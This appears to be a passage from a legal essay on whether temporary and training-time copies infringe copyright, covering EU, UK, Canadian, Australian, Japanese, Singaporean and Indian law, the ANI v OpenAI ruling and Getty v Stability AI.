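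The publishers argued that the copies could not be essential, because a person can read a newspaper and summarize it without scanning anything. The CJEU replied that writing the summaries came after the process and was not part of it. The process was an electronic keyword search, which needed the copies because a computer can't search a paper page.

That answer makes the condition much easier to meet than it sounds. Infopaq's copies are merely convenient if the process is "summarizing the news", but unavoidable if it is "searching newspapers by computer". Almost any copy is essential to a process that a court describes narrowly enough, so the exception's real limits have to come from its other conditions.

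### Lawful use without permission

The exception covers copies that intermediaries such as internet providers make while passing data between other people. Infopaq and Mrs Murphy were not intermediaries, so they had to show that their copies served a lawful use. Under the directive's preamble, a use is lawful if the owner has authorized it or the law does not restrict it.

Mrs Murphy used a Greek decoder in Britain without authorization. The CJEU nevertheless held that the copies in the decoder and on the screen had a lawful purpose, because neither EU nor British law restricts merely receiving a broadcast and displaying it in private. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the same judgment treated showing the matches to customers as a communication to the public, which did need permission.

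Lord Sumption reconciled the two holdings in the UK Supreme Court's *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* (2013). In his view, Article 5(1) concerns only the reproduction right, so a use can be lawful for the article's purposes even if it infringes a different right. He also noted that the EU legislature did not adopt an advisory committee's suggestion that any reproduction amounting to consumption of a work should require the owner's permission. If it had, the lawful-use limb would have had very little effect, because owners seldom sue over uses they have authorized.

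In its 2012 order, the CJEU applied the same reasoning to Infopaq. The publishers had not authorized the summaries, but neither EU nor Danish law prevents a person from reading an article and summarizing it. Copies that only help someone read and summarize faster therefore serve a lawful use.

### Value beyond the use itself

Every copy that gives access to a work has some economic value, because the work itself does. In *QC Leisure* the CJEU recognized that the exception would be pointless if this value disqualified the copy, so it asked whether the copy brings an advantage beyond that of receiving the broadcast. The copies in Mrs Murphy's decoder brought no further advantage, because they were an inseparable part of watching television and viewers weren't aware of them.

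Infopaq's copies saved the company money by saving its staff time. The CJEU accepted such savings in 2012, because temporary copies are meant to help people use works more efficiently. A company fails the condition if it is likely to profit from exploiting the temporary copies themselves.

The exception also doesn't apply if the copying changes the work, because the copies then enable the use of something different. The court didn't define what counts as a change. Infopaq's software turned paper into an image, the image into text, and the text into an extract, and the judges never suggested that this broke the rule. A change of format alone is therefore probably allowed, but it's unclear how much further a process can go.

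### Streams from unlicensed sources

Article 5(5) of the directive adds a general safeguard known as the three-step test. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the work's normal exploitation, and may not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. In the 2012 *Infopaq* order, the CJEU held that copies meeting the five conditions automatically meet the last two requirements. Lord Sumption likewise thought that Article 5(5) imposed no further restriction and served to keep judges from reading Article 5(1) more broadly than its purpose requires.

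The test mattered more in the CJEU's *Brein v Filmspeler* (2017). Jack Wullems sold a media player, the "filmspeler", that connected to a television. He had loaded it with add-ons made by others, some of which linked to websites that streamed films without the owners' consent. His advertising stressed that buyers could watch such material easily and for free. Brein, a Dutch foundation that protects copyright owners, asked him to stop in May 2014 and sued him that July.

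Wullems relied on the exception because his customers only watched streams and the player kept only temporary copies. Under a generous reading of *QC Leisure* he had a respectable argument, because copyright law does not restrict watching a film at home.

The CJEU held that the copies did not satisfy "Article 5(1) and (5)". The judges observed that buyers of the player, as a rule, deliberately sought out a free and unauthorized supply of films. They added that such viewing usually reduces lawful sales and so harms the normal exploitation of the works and the owners' legitimate interests. The concluding passage doesn't identify which of the five conditions the copies failed, and the court's reasoning draws mostly on the three-step test.

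The ruling is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that the three-step test adds nothing once a copy meets the five conditions. One possible explanation is that it matters whether the supplier had permission, even if a viewer doesn't need permission of her own. Mrs Murphy's decoder received a broadcast that the league had licensed in Greece, while nobody had licensed the sites that Wullems's player reached. The court also mentioned the buyers' knowledge, but it did not decide what happens to someone who watches a pirated stream believing that it is legitimate.

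### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom made temporary copies subject to copyright thirteen years before the EU directive. Section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats electronic storage of a work in any medium as copying, and section 17(6) includes copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. There was no general exception for such copies until 2003, when the government added section 28A to implement Article 5(1) of the directive. Section 28A repeats the directive's conditions but does not apply to computer programs or databases, which have their own rules.

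*Sony v. Ball* (2004) concerned chips that let PlayStation 2 consoles play unauthorized discs. The console loaded parts of a game into RAM, and the High Court had to decide whether a memory chip could be an "infringing copy", which the Act defines as a kind of article. The judge ruled that it could, but only while it contained the data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes a later judge who relied on this point in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator.

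In British law, a chip that holds a game is an infringing copy for as long as it holds the game, even if that is only half a second. This rule is simpler than the American one, and it makes the exception in section 28A much more important.

The leading British decision on that section concerned Meltwater, which indexed newspaper websites and gave its customers reports on articles containing keywords they chose. Each entry in a report contained the headline as a link, the opening words of the article and a few words around the keyword. Meltwater had agreed to take a licence from the publishers, and its customers needed one too if they received the reports by email, because an email stays on the customer's disk until someone deletes it. The dispute was about whether customers who only read the reports on Meltwater's website also needed a licence.

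Two lower courts held that these customers needed a licence, mainly because the copies on their computers resulted from their own choice to visit the page. That reasoning would have made almost everyone who browses the web an infringer. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2013. Lord Sumption, with whom the other four judges agreed, wrote that the directive's preamble mentions "acts which enable browsing", and that browsing is done by the reader, not the network.

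The publishers' lawyer pointed out that a reader can extend the life of a copy by shutting the computer down with pages still in the cache, enlarging the cache in the settings, or leaving a page on the screen indefinitely. Lord Sumption called these "rather artificial" ways of prolonging an automatic process. He thought the important question was whether a person had to decide to delete the copy. He also thought the rule on temporary copies was meant to distinguish using a computer to view a work from using it to record one.

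The publishers also warned of large-scale piracy that would be hard to detect. Lord Sumption replied that reading a pirated book has never infringed copyright, and that owners can still sue whoever uploads the material. He thought it more sensible to collect one substantial fee from Meltwater than tiny sums from its many readers. His arguments are strong for ordinary browsing but weaker for readers who seek out pirated copies, as the buyers of Wullems's player did. Four years later, the CJEU refused to protect those buyers.

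The Supreme Court had reached a view but asked the CJEU to confirm it because the answer affected millions of people across the EU. British courts still generally follow CJEU rulings made before the Brexit transition period ended at the end of 2020, though the higher courts may depart from them. British courts may consider later rulings, including any judgment in *Austro-Mechana*, but need not follow them.

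### A browser's cache under the five conditions

The CJEU answered in *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd and Others* (2014). It ruled without an Advocate General's opinion, which, as The IPKat explains, the court does only in cases that raise no new point of law. The ruling covers a reader who opens a page without downloading or printing it. Suppose a reader in Dublin opens the taxi investigation on the New York Times's own website. Her browser displays the article and also stores it in a cache on her hard disk, so the page loads faster if she returns.

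A cached article is temporary because the browser will eventually replace it with other pages. How soon that happens depends on the size of the cache and how much the user browses, and the CJEU set no maximum time.

The copy on a reader's screen disappears when she leaves the page, and the CJEU classed such copies as transient. The cached copy is less clearly transient, because it remains on the disk after she closes the article. The court avoided that question by holding that cached copies are incidental. IPPT's *On-screen and cached copies when viewing a website* (2014) reproduces passages that give two reasons for this. The process of viewing websites wholly determines the purpose of the cached copies, and users can't make them outside that process. Lord Sumption had gone further and considered the cached copies both transient and incidental.

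The cached article is also an integral and essential part of a technological process. The browser creates and deletes it while displaying websites, and the court accepted that the internet could not handle the volume of traffic without caches. It acknowledged that a browser can work without a cache, but less efficiently, so "essential" means something closer to "needed for the process to work well".

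The CJEU did not examine the remaining two conditions because the Supreme Court had already decided them. The sole purpose of the cached article is to let the Dublin reader view the page, and the law doesn't restrict viewing. The cached article has no independent economic significance, because all she gains from it is the chance to read the article.

The CJEU then applied the three-step test. It considered viewing websites a special case and a normal exploitation of the works on them. It also found that viewing did not unreasonably harm copyright owners, because website publishers must already get the owners' permission, and it saw no reason to require a second permission from each reader.

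The result changes if she saves the article to her desktop. The new file will stay there until she deletes it, so it isn't temporary and she needs another justification for it. If she goes to a site she knows is offering the article without permission, the *Filmspeler* ruling suggests even the cached copy infringes, although that case concerned films and a device built to find them. A reader who follows a search result to the same site without knowing the article is pirated has a better argument that the exception applies. Lord Sumption thought it unacceptable to make people liable for finding such a page by accident, but the CJEU has not directly decided whether the exception protects them.

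## India, Canada, Australia, Japan and Singapore

No treaty settles whether a temporary copy counts as a reproduction, which is one reason the answer varies by country. In December 1996, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, held a conference in Geneva to update copyright for the internet. Article 7 of the draft treaty would have extended the reproduction right to every copy, permanent or temporary, while letting each country exempt transient or incidental copies made in the course of an authorized or lawful use.

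Telephone and internet companies lobbied against the article because their machines copy everything they carry, and many delegations shared their worry. The conference dropped the article and instead adopted an agreed statement, a note on how to read the treaty. The statement confirms that the reproduction right in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, applies in full to digital works. It adds that storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction. Delegates did not define "storage", so a government can read it to include a RAM buffer or to cover only lasting copies. They passed the sentence on storage by majority vote, not consensus, so it is poor evidence of what every signatory accepted.

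Some governments then wrote something like the abandoned rule into their own law. The EU's InfoSoc Directive closely resembles the draft article, except that it requires member states to exempt some temporary copies, which the draft left optional. The United States, which had wanted the treaty to cover temporary copies, pursued the same aim through free trade agreements with Singapore (2003) and Australia (2004). These required both countries to give authors control over temporary copies, including "temporary storage in electronic form". Canada, Japan and India made no such promise to the United States and worked out their own positions.

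### Canada and Australia

The leading Canadian case concerned copies that the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) made inside its own systems, for example when staff loaded a finished programme into the digital library from which it went on air. The CBC already paid to broadcast the music in its programmes, but SODRAC, a society that licenses the copying of music, wanted a further fee for these copies. The CBC replied that the copies only made broadcasting more efficient. It relied on the principle of technological neutrality, under which a change of technology alone shouldn't increase what a user owes.

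In *CBC v. SODRAC* (2015), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the copies CBC made while preparing its broadcasts needed a licence. Canadian law gives authors a right over copying separate from the right over broadcasting. Parliament had also passed narrow exceptions for some short-lived broadcast recordings, and those exceptions would have been pointless if nobody needed permission to make the recordings. The U.S. Copyright Office had used the same argument in 2001. However, the majority thought technological neutrality was relevant to the licence fee, and told the Copyright Board, the tribunal that sets such fees, to reconsider the amount on that basis.

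Since 2012, section 30.71 of Canada's Copyright Act has excused a copy if it is an essential part of a technological process, its only purpose is to facilitate a use that doesn't infringe, and it exists only for the duration of the process. Unlike the EU's exception, the section has no condition about economic significance. But its limit on duration is stricter, because it doesn't allow incidental copies to outlast the process. A programme that the CBC kept in its archive would exceed that limit.

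In *Stevens v. Sony* (2005), the High Court of Australia took the opposite view of RAM from the English court in *Sony v. Ball*, a case about similar PlayStation chips. Eddy Stevens sold and fitted chips that let a PlayStation run unauthorized discs. To win, Sony had to show that the lock the chips defeated was there to prevent infringement. Whoever burned the disc had already infringed before anyone played it, so Sony argued that playing the game infringed again by copying part of its code into RAM. The court rejected this because, at the relevant time, Australian law counted storage as a reproduction only if someone could reproduce the work from it, and a player couldn't get the code back out of the console's RAM without extra hardware.

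A new statutory definition had already taken effect in January 2005, before the court ruled. Under it, storage counts whether or not anyone can reproduce the work from it. Parliament adopted the definition to carry out the agreement with the United States, and added an exception. Section 43B excuses a temporary copy made incidentally as a necessary part of a technical process of using a copy of the work. The older section 43A excuses temporary copies made in sending or receiving a communication, unless the communication itself infringes.

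Section 43B doesn't protect a later use of the temporary copy outside the original process. It also doesn't apply if the source is an infringing copy or if the use infringes. Someone who opens a pirated e-book therefore loses the exception, even if they thought the book was legitimate. In *Filmspeler*, the CJEU also refused to protect people who watched pirated films, but it stressed that they had deliberately sought them out.

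### Japan and Singapore

In 2000 the Tokyo District Court held that a listener's satellite music receiver did not reproduce songs when it briefly held pieces of them in RAM. Japan's legislature has since made the question less important by passing broad exceptions to copyright, most recently in amendments that took effect in January 2019.

Article 47-4 of Japan's Copyright Act covers copies that accompany some other use of a work on a computer, such as a cache that makes a page display smoothly, a copy that a network provider keeps to prevent delays, or a backup made during a repair. The much broader Article 30-4 allows any use of a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them, and it lists data analysis as an example. The article sets no limit on how long a copy may last, so a developer can keep a training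 corpus for years.

Neither article applies if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs added that Article 30-4 does not cover training meant to make a model output the creative expression in its training works, because enjoyment is then one of the purposes.

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 counts transient copies as copies but excuses temporary ones made in the technical process of a lawful communication. Section 244 permits copying for "computational data analysis", so developers don't have to fit their training into the temporary-copy exception. The definition includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, and the Act's illustration is training an image-recognition program.

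Singapore's section 244 permits copying for computational data analysis only if the developer has lawful access to the work, so the developer can't get around a paywall. It may not use the copies for anything else, and may share them only to verify results or for collaborative research. It generally can't copy from a source it knew was infringing. If the developer meets these conditions, a contract can't override the permission. Japan's Article 30-4 doesn't expressly require lawful access and depends mainly on the developer's purpose. In both countries, a developer that meets the conditions has little reason to argue that its training copies are temporary.

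### India's rules on storage

India has no exception for data analysis and no general exception for temporary copies. Section 14(a)(i) of its Copyright Act 1957 gives authors the right to reproduce a work "in any material form". In 1994 Parliament added that this includes storing the work in any medium by electronic means.

Two clauses added to India's Copyright Act in 2012 excuse some transient storage. Section 52(1)(b) covers transient or incidental storage purely in the technical process of electronic transmission or communication to the public. Section 52(1)(c) covers transient or incidental storage for the purpose of providing links, access or integration, as a search engine does. Section 52(1)(c) doesn't apply if the owner has expressly prohibited the links, access or integration, or if the person responsible knows or has good reason to believe that the stored copy infringes. After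 a written complaint, that person must stop facilitating access for 21 days, and may resume if no court order arrives in that time.

Both clauses are narrower than the EU's five-condition exception, which also covers temporary copies that enable any lawful use. They fit a company that passes works on to readers better than one that stores articles to analyse them. In *ANI v. Open AI*, a post on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, Mahajan (2025) expected a defence of transient or incidental storage to be weak for generative AI because of how developers process and store their data.

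### ANI v. OpenAI

The first major Indian ruling on AI training came in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), a suit that the news agency Asian News International (ANI) filed against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. ANI sought an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from storing and using its articles until the trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused it on 24 July 2026, after 21 days of hearings. His findings are prima facie, meaning provisional, and he wrote that they would have no bearing on the final outcome.

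OpenAI first argued that Indian law did not apply to its training, which took place on servers in the United States. The judge disagreed. He saw storage abroad as the last step in a process that began when OpenAI accessed the articles in India, and he thought a company could otherwise avoid Indian copyright law by moving storage overseas.

He then held that section 14(a)(i) covers temporary as well as permanent storage, whatever its purpose. Like the U.S. Copyright Office, he thought that deleting the articles later would not undo the copying. OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily during training, so it needed a defence.

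The judge ruled only on OpenAI's defence under section 52(1)(a)(i), which permits "fair dealing" with a work for "private or personal use, including research". He did not rely on the provisions on transient storage, sections 52(1)(b) and (c). Section 52(1)(b) comes up only in his summary of the arguments, where Adarsh Ramanujan, one of two experts appointed to assist the court, and the Indian Music Industry, a trade body, both argued that copies made in training were not transient or incidental. He cited section 52(1)(c) only to show that Parliament mentions infringing copies when it wants to exclude them. The ruling therefore leaves open whether any training copy is transient under Indian law.

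### ANI's examples of copying

ANI also claimed that ChatGPT had memorized its articles and was reproducing them for users. The examples the judge tabulated came from articles published in August and September 2024. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2022 and GPT-4o's in April 2024, so neither model could have memorized them. The judge inferred that ChatGPT had probably fetched them from ANI's website through retrieval-augmented generation.

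ANI's lawyers concentrated on an interview, which ANI had translated from Hindi, with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, an Indian javelin thrower who had just won an Olympic silver medal. When asked what she had said about the Pakistani gold medallist, ChatGPT gave a summary in different words. ANI then asked it to "try to tell me exactly what she said", and ChatGPT produced part of a quotation that also appeared in ANI's article. The judge called this an adversarial prompt, one designed to manipulate the output. That seems harsh, since a reader who wants an accurate quotation might type the same thing. He also reasoned that the speaker, not ANI, probably owned the copyright in her words and the right to translate them.

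He compared each article as a whole with ChatGPT's response and found no substantial similarity. This test is harder for the publisher to meet than the EU's, under which eleven copied words can be enough. He also distinguished a Munich ruling against OpenAI over song lyrics, because ChatGPT had reproduced those lyrics verbatim in response to simple prompts with its search function excluded.

These findings establish little about what OpenAI's models contain. The judge rejected, for now, ANI's contention that OpenAI permanently stores its training data to memorize and regurgitate it, but he left the disputed facts for trial. He did not decide whether the weights are a copy. He held that the particular retrieval-based answers before him did not infringe, but noted that ANI had not pleaded the wider question of whether such answers can infringe. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, an analysis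 by an Indian law firm, also treats that question as open.

### Training as private research

To decide whether the defence applied, the judge asked whether OpenAI had stored the articles for a purpose the section permits, and then whether the dealing was fair.

ANI argued that a company training a commercial product is not engaged in private use. The judge replied that several other clauses of section 52 expressly require a use to be non-commercial, but this one doesn't. He thought "personal" might refer only to individuals, but "private" had to mean something more and could include a company. OpenAI kept the stored articles in a closed space where the public could not read them, so he considered the use private.

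He accepted that training is research because it analyses text to generate new knowledge. Parliament could not have had language models in mind when it last amended the clause in 2012, but he held that courts should read an old statute in the light of new technology. He relied partly on a 1996 ruling in which the Indian Supreme Court allowed expert evidence on typewriting under an 1872 law passed when typewriters were practically unknown. He also cited a Canadian ruling that lawyers conduct research even when they do it for profit.

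ANI's last objection to the defence was that OpenAI held infringing copies. The clause's explanatory note on electronic storage mentions a computer program "which is not itself an infringing copy". The judge concluded from the position of the commas that this condition applies only to programs, not articles. He added that OpenAI had taken the articles from ANI's free website, and ANI did not allege that OpenAI had got around a paywall or used an unauthorized source. Intepat points out that the ruling doesn't settle whether the defence covers pirated or access-controlled material.

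The judge found no single test for fairness in earlier Indian rulings, so he devised three factors for the case. He asked whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether the use competed with ANI or damaged its business, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. He decided all three in OpenAI's favour. ANI had offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, and he thought ChatGPT's summaries, which included references to ANI's site, were not substitutes for ANI's articles.

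His answer on the first factor is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. He wrote that he had seen no instance of OpenAI using ANI's works for anything except training, but he had earlier suggested that ChatGPT produced ANI's examples by fetching the articles while answering, which is a different use. He also did not consider whether fetching an article involves storing it, although on his reading of section 14 even brief storage is a reproduction.

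ANI also hadn't shown that OpenAI had trained on any particular article, and the judge said the claim had no factual foundation. He examined the defence only because of OpenAI's general admission. According to Intepat, the analysis is based on admitted temporary storage, so it's weak support for a developer that keeps a permanent library.

The remaining considerations also weighed against an injunction. In October 2024 ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money could compensate ANI if it won at trial. ANI could also have blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and OpenAI had itself blocked ANI's site by then. The judge thought an injunction would harm ChatGPT's millions of Indian users and the development of Indian models.

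### Criticism and appeal

The main criticism is that the ruling turns India's limited list of permitted purposes into something close to American fair use. Before the ruling, Ramanujan had argued to the judge that the process of training may be private, but the use is not, because training produces output for the public. The judge answered that research normally happens in private and only its results reach the public. This is a fair description of research, but the same reasoning would make almost any copying inside a company private, leaving the fairness test as almost the only limit on it.

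The judge's use of American cases strengthens this criticism. He acknowledged that the American four-factor test does not apply in India, and that a larger bench of his own court had held that decisions applying it have no persuasive value there. Yet he relied on passages from *Bartz v. Anthropic* and a second California fair use ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta*, to support his finding that ChatGPT does not replace ANI's articles.

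The ruling also differs from the proposal of a committee led by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. The committee proposed that developers could train on any lawfully accessed work but would have to pay royalties set by law, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge thought that needing licences from many sources would make developing a language model uneconomic. That is a good objection to negotiating separately with every publisher, but a much weaker one to a single compulsory licence.

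ANI appealed. According to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), ANI argues that Indian law allows fair dealing but not the broader fair use, and that "private or personal use, including research" does not cover commercial exploitation at scale. On 15 September 2026 a two-judge bench told OpenAI to respond and listed the appeal for a further hearing on 5 December.

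## The view that training leaves no copy in the model

The Delhi judge did not decide whether OpenAI's weights contain ANI's articles. Developers and a number of scholars argue that weights do not contain the texts a model was trained on, or at least not in a sense that matters to copyright. They say a training text stays in memory only until the next batch overwrites it, leaving a set of numbers that describe how words or shapes tend to go together. If the model later produces something that resembles the text, they argue, it does so because a user prompted it, and any infringement lies in that output.

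Few people who hold this view deny that developers copy works while building a model, but they argue that no copy remains in the finished model.

### The developers' pleadings

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted that it had downloaded every image in the training dataset to Amazon's servers and that each training step made temporary copies of images in GPU memory. But it denied that the weights had ever contained any photograph. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records Stability's argument that its model had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work".

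In *Like Company*, the Hungarian case on which Advocate General Szpunar advised, Google was defending a chatbot's answer. The publisher had asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarize one of the publisher's articles, about a singer who wanted to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. Google argued that generating the answer involved no reproduction, and that if it did, one of two EU exceptions excused it: the temporary-copy exception or the text and data mining (TDM) exception, which allows copying for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out.

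Both companies argue first that training leaves no copy in the model, but neither explains at length in its pleading why numbers derived from a work are not a form of the work. Scholars have supplied most of that argument.

### The argument from statistics

The fullest European version of this view is *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026), a Google-funded study by six law professors. The professors start from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas, styles or methods. They argue that training discards most of the exact wording and keeps correlations drawn from billions or trillions of tokens, to which one article contributes almost nothing, so "parameters are not expression" and weights record facts about language.

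Supporters of this view find support in the CJEU's rulings. In *Infopaq*, media monitoring software had saved actual strings of eleven words. In *Pelham*, the court held that a sample taken from a sound recording does not infringe if it has been altered so that the ear can't recognise it. In *Mio/Konektra*, a later case on furniture design, the court likewise considered whether the original's creative elements reappear recognisably. On this reasoning, a model's weights are not a copy of a news article, because nobody could recognise the article in them.

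Proponents of this view also argue that if training on a work made the weights a copy of it, every model would be a copy of all its training data, and copyright owners would control learning. By the same logic, they say, a person who studies protected books would infringe copyright.

Bonadio and colleagues accept that the buffers, caches and tokenized files used in training a model can, "taken strictly", be reproductions, but they call these copies "ancillary, transient and incidental" and "not the learning event". So they answer "no" to the Hungarian court's question whether training is reproduction, although nobody can train a model without making such copies. Their answer depends on defining training as only the adjustment of the weights. Szpunar used the word more broadly and concluded that training does involve reproduction.

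The argument that training leaves no copy in the weights is strong for an ordinary text that a model saw once. It is even stronger in *Like Company*, because the training data for the Gemini version in question ended in February 2023 and the dolphin article appeared that July, so the article couldn't have left any trace in those weights.

The appeal to recognisability is weaker. In *Pelham* the judges considered what a listener hears when the record plays, not whether anyone could recognise the tune by inspecting the data on the disc. The equivalent test for a model is to run it and read the output, and Bonadio and colleagues accept that in rare cases the output is a passage from the training data. The comparison with human learning also leaves out a relevant difference. Someone who knows a poem by heart has not made a copy of it, but a model, unlike that person's memory, can be downloaded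 onto a laptop.

### The argument that only outputs should count

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They are computer scientists and legal scholars in Israel, and they write mainly about American law. They accept that weights hold information about training data, and theorists have proved that for some learning problems a model must retain such information. But the proofs don't show whether the model retains the author's wording or unprotected facts, and some assume that whoever extracts the information already knows a good deal about the data.

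Their main argument concerns how a work is retrieved. A PDF or MP3 file is a copy because standard software returns the work exactly. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds contains just as much information, yet arguably it isn't a copy. They think the methods researchers use to extract text from models have little in common with a PDF reader, and they call extraction a "noisy, unreliable procedure that incorporates prior knowledge and intent". Researchers who recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* from language models did so by typing in other passages of the book. Getty produced images with its own watermark by imitating the wording of its own captions. Scientists have also reconstructed pictures from brain scans of people looking at them, using software that fills in the missing parts, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

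Haviv and colleagues add that the user starts the process, and they rely on *CoStar* and *Cablevision*, in which American courts declined to treat the owner of an automatic system as the person who made its users' copies. These cases give the argument less support than Haviv and colleagues suggest, because the courts decided who made a copy, not whether one existed. In *Cablevision*, no recording existed on the company's disks until a customer asked for one, whereas anything a model has memorized is in the weights before anyone uses it.

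Their paper is more persuasive about what to measure. Copyright protects a factual news report only against near-verbatim copying, but it protects a well-developed fictional character even in new scenes. Tests for memorization can therefore count material that copyright hardly protects, such as phone numbers and stock images of mannequins, and miss a drawing of Super Mario in a pose that appears in no training image. Haviv and colleagues would instead examine the output and ask whether it is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the work.

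These are good questions about outputs, but they don't establish that weights can never also be a copy, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. It gives a counterexample, the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which answers a query by finding the most similar training examples and whose parameters are the training data. It argues that existing extraction experiments fail to prove that there is a copy in the model.

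Some legal scholars go further. Haviv and colleagues report that Oren Bracha regards the physical side of copying as outside the expression that copyright protects, and that others would exempt "non-expressive" uses, such as text mining. Applied fully, this approach would excuse even a perfect copy inside the weights, as long as the developer used it only for computation. It is easier to defend as a proposal for reform than as a reading of current statutes. The American definition depends on whether people *can* perceive or reproduce the work from the object, so a pirated novel on a disk is a copy even if no one opens the file.

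### What was left of Getty's claim

The court decision that best supports this view is Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's judgment in Getty's case against Stability, given on 4 November 2025 after a trial in June. Getty had alleged that Stability scraped millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, but by closing submissions it had abandoned most of its copyright case. It dropped the claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It dropped the claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing images, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. It also dropped a database claim that depended on the other two. Getty succeeded in part on trade marks, because some versions of the model had put its watermark on generated pictures.

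The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that others may have made. Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibit importing or commercially distributing an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27(3), an imported article also counts as an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".

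Getty relied on the word "making". It argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them required copying its photographs, which would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. On this argument, the infringing copy was imported whenever someone in Britain downloaded the weights. Getty accepted that the weights did not contain any of its photographs. The leading judgment for the view that a model is not a copy therefore comes from a case in which neither side argued that the model contained the copied works.

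### What an infringing copy must be

The judge rejected Stability's first argument, that an "article" has to be a physical object. The Act counts electronic storage in any medium as copying, so she saw no reason why Parliament would have excluded cloud storage, which didn't exist when the Act was passed in 1988. A copy that exists only as data can therefore be an article, and downloading it can count as importing it.

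Stability succeeded with its second answer, that an infringing copy must at some point be a copy. Both sides relied on *Sony v. Ball*, in which a PlayStation's memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held game data. Getty stressed the earlier judge's remark that an article infringes "because of the manner in which it is made" and need not remain a copy afterwards. Smith replied that the chip had at least held the game for a moment. Stability accepted that even a fleeting copy would be enough, but Smith found that the weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy" and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

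Under *Sony v. Ball*, the infringing articles in Stability's training run would be Amazon's disks and GPUs, which held Getty's photographs as the console's chip held Sony's game. But Getty argued that the infringing article was the model, which was computed from the photographs while they were on those machines.

Getty also warned that developers could avoid British copyright by copying abroad and importing the results. The judge thought Parliament could not have meant the rule on infringing copies to cover something that isn't a copy. That answer assumes the point in dispute, since Getty argued that Parliament had defined "infringing copy" by how an article is made. Her better argument is that the Act uses the word "copy" in that phrase and defines copying a few sections earlier, so it would be odd if the phrase covered things that had never been copies.

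### What the experts agreed, and what they didn't say

The judge accepted unchallenged evidence from Professor Brox, one of the technical experts, that a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns the statistics of patterns associated with words in the training captions. Such a model cannot store all its training images, because its weights are far smaller than the dataset. The experts agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the billions of training images.

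According to a technical primer that both sides accepted, the software compresses each image into a smaller representation and adds random noise. It then adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the noise, which lets the model recover what the noise destroyed. As with text, one image has only a limited effect on the weights unless many others change them in the same way.

But the experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to training images. The primer says that a network can generalize and memorize at once, using most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual images. It says the main cause is presumably duplicated training images, combined with unusual patterns that the network can't easily represent along with the rest. This is consistent with Brox's point about size, because a model too small to store all its training images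 can still store a few of them.

The judge's statement that the weights never stored a copy rests on a lack of evidence. She noted that nothing showed the model had memorized any Getty photograph, and that Getty didn't say it had. Her legal ruling, that an infringing copy must have been a copy at some time, applies to every model, but her factual finding covers only the works in the case. The owner of a photograph that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, could accept the ruling and still argue that the weights contain that picture.

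The judgment also doesn't decide whether training without a licence infringes copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes this and concludes that companies can train abroad beyond the reach of British copyright. That conclusion is too broad if the finished model has memorized protected material, because the ruling on intangible articles would then help the copyright owner to sue over downloads in Britain.

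### The appeal

On 16 December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, on every ground it had proposed. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". No court had considered it for an AI model before. She also dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned, but required the order to record that Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions before dropping them, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them.

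In 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing at which Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. The central issue on appeal is whether an article can be an infringing copy because making it involved infringement, even if it never contained the work.

In case she was wrong about the law, Smith made many of the factual findings that would be needed if Getty succeeds. She found that people in Britain had downloaded the relevant versions many times, perhaps millions, and that this counted as importation. She also found that Stability had distributed the weights commercially through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that it knew its training data came from the web without the owners' consent and included pictures with Getty's watermark. Stability would still not be liable for DreamStudio,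 its hosted service, because the service ran on servers abroad and never sent users the model.

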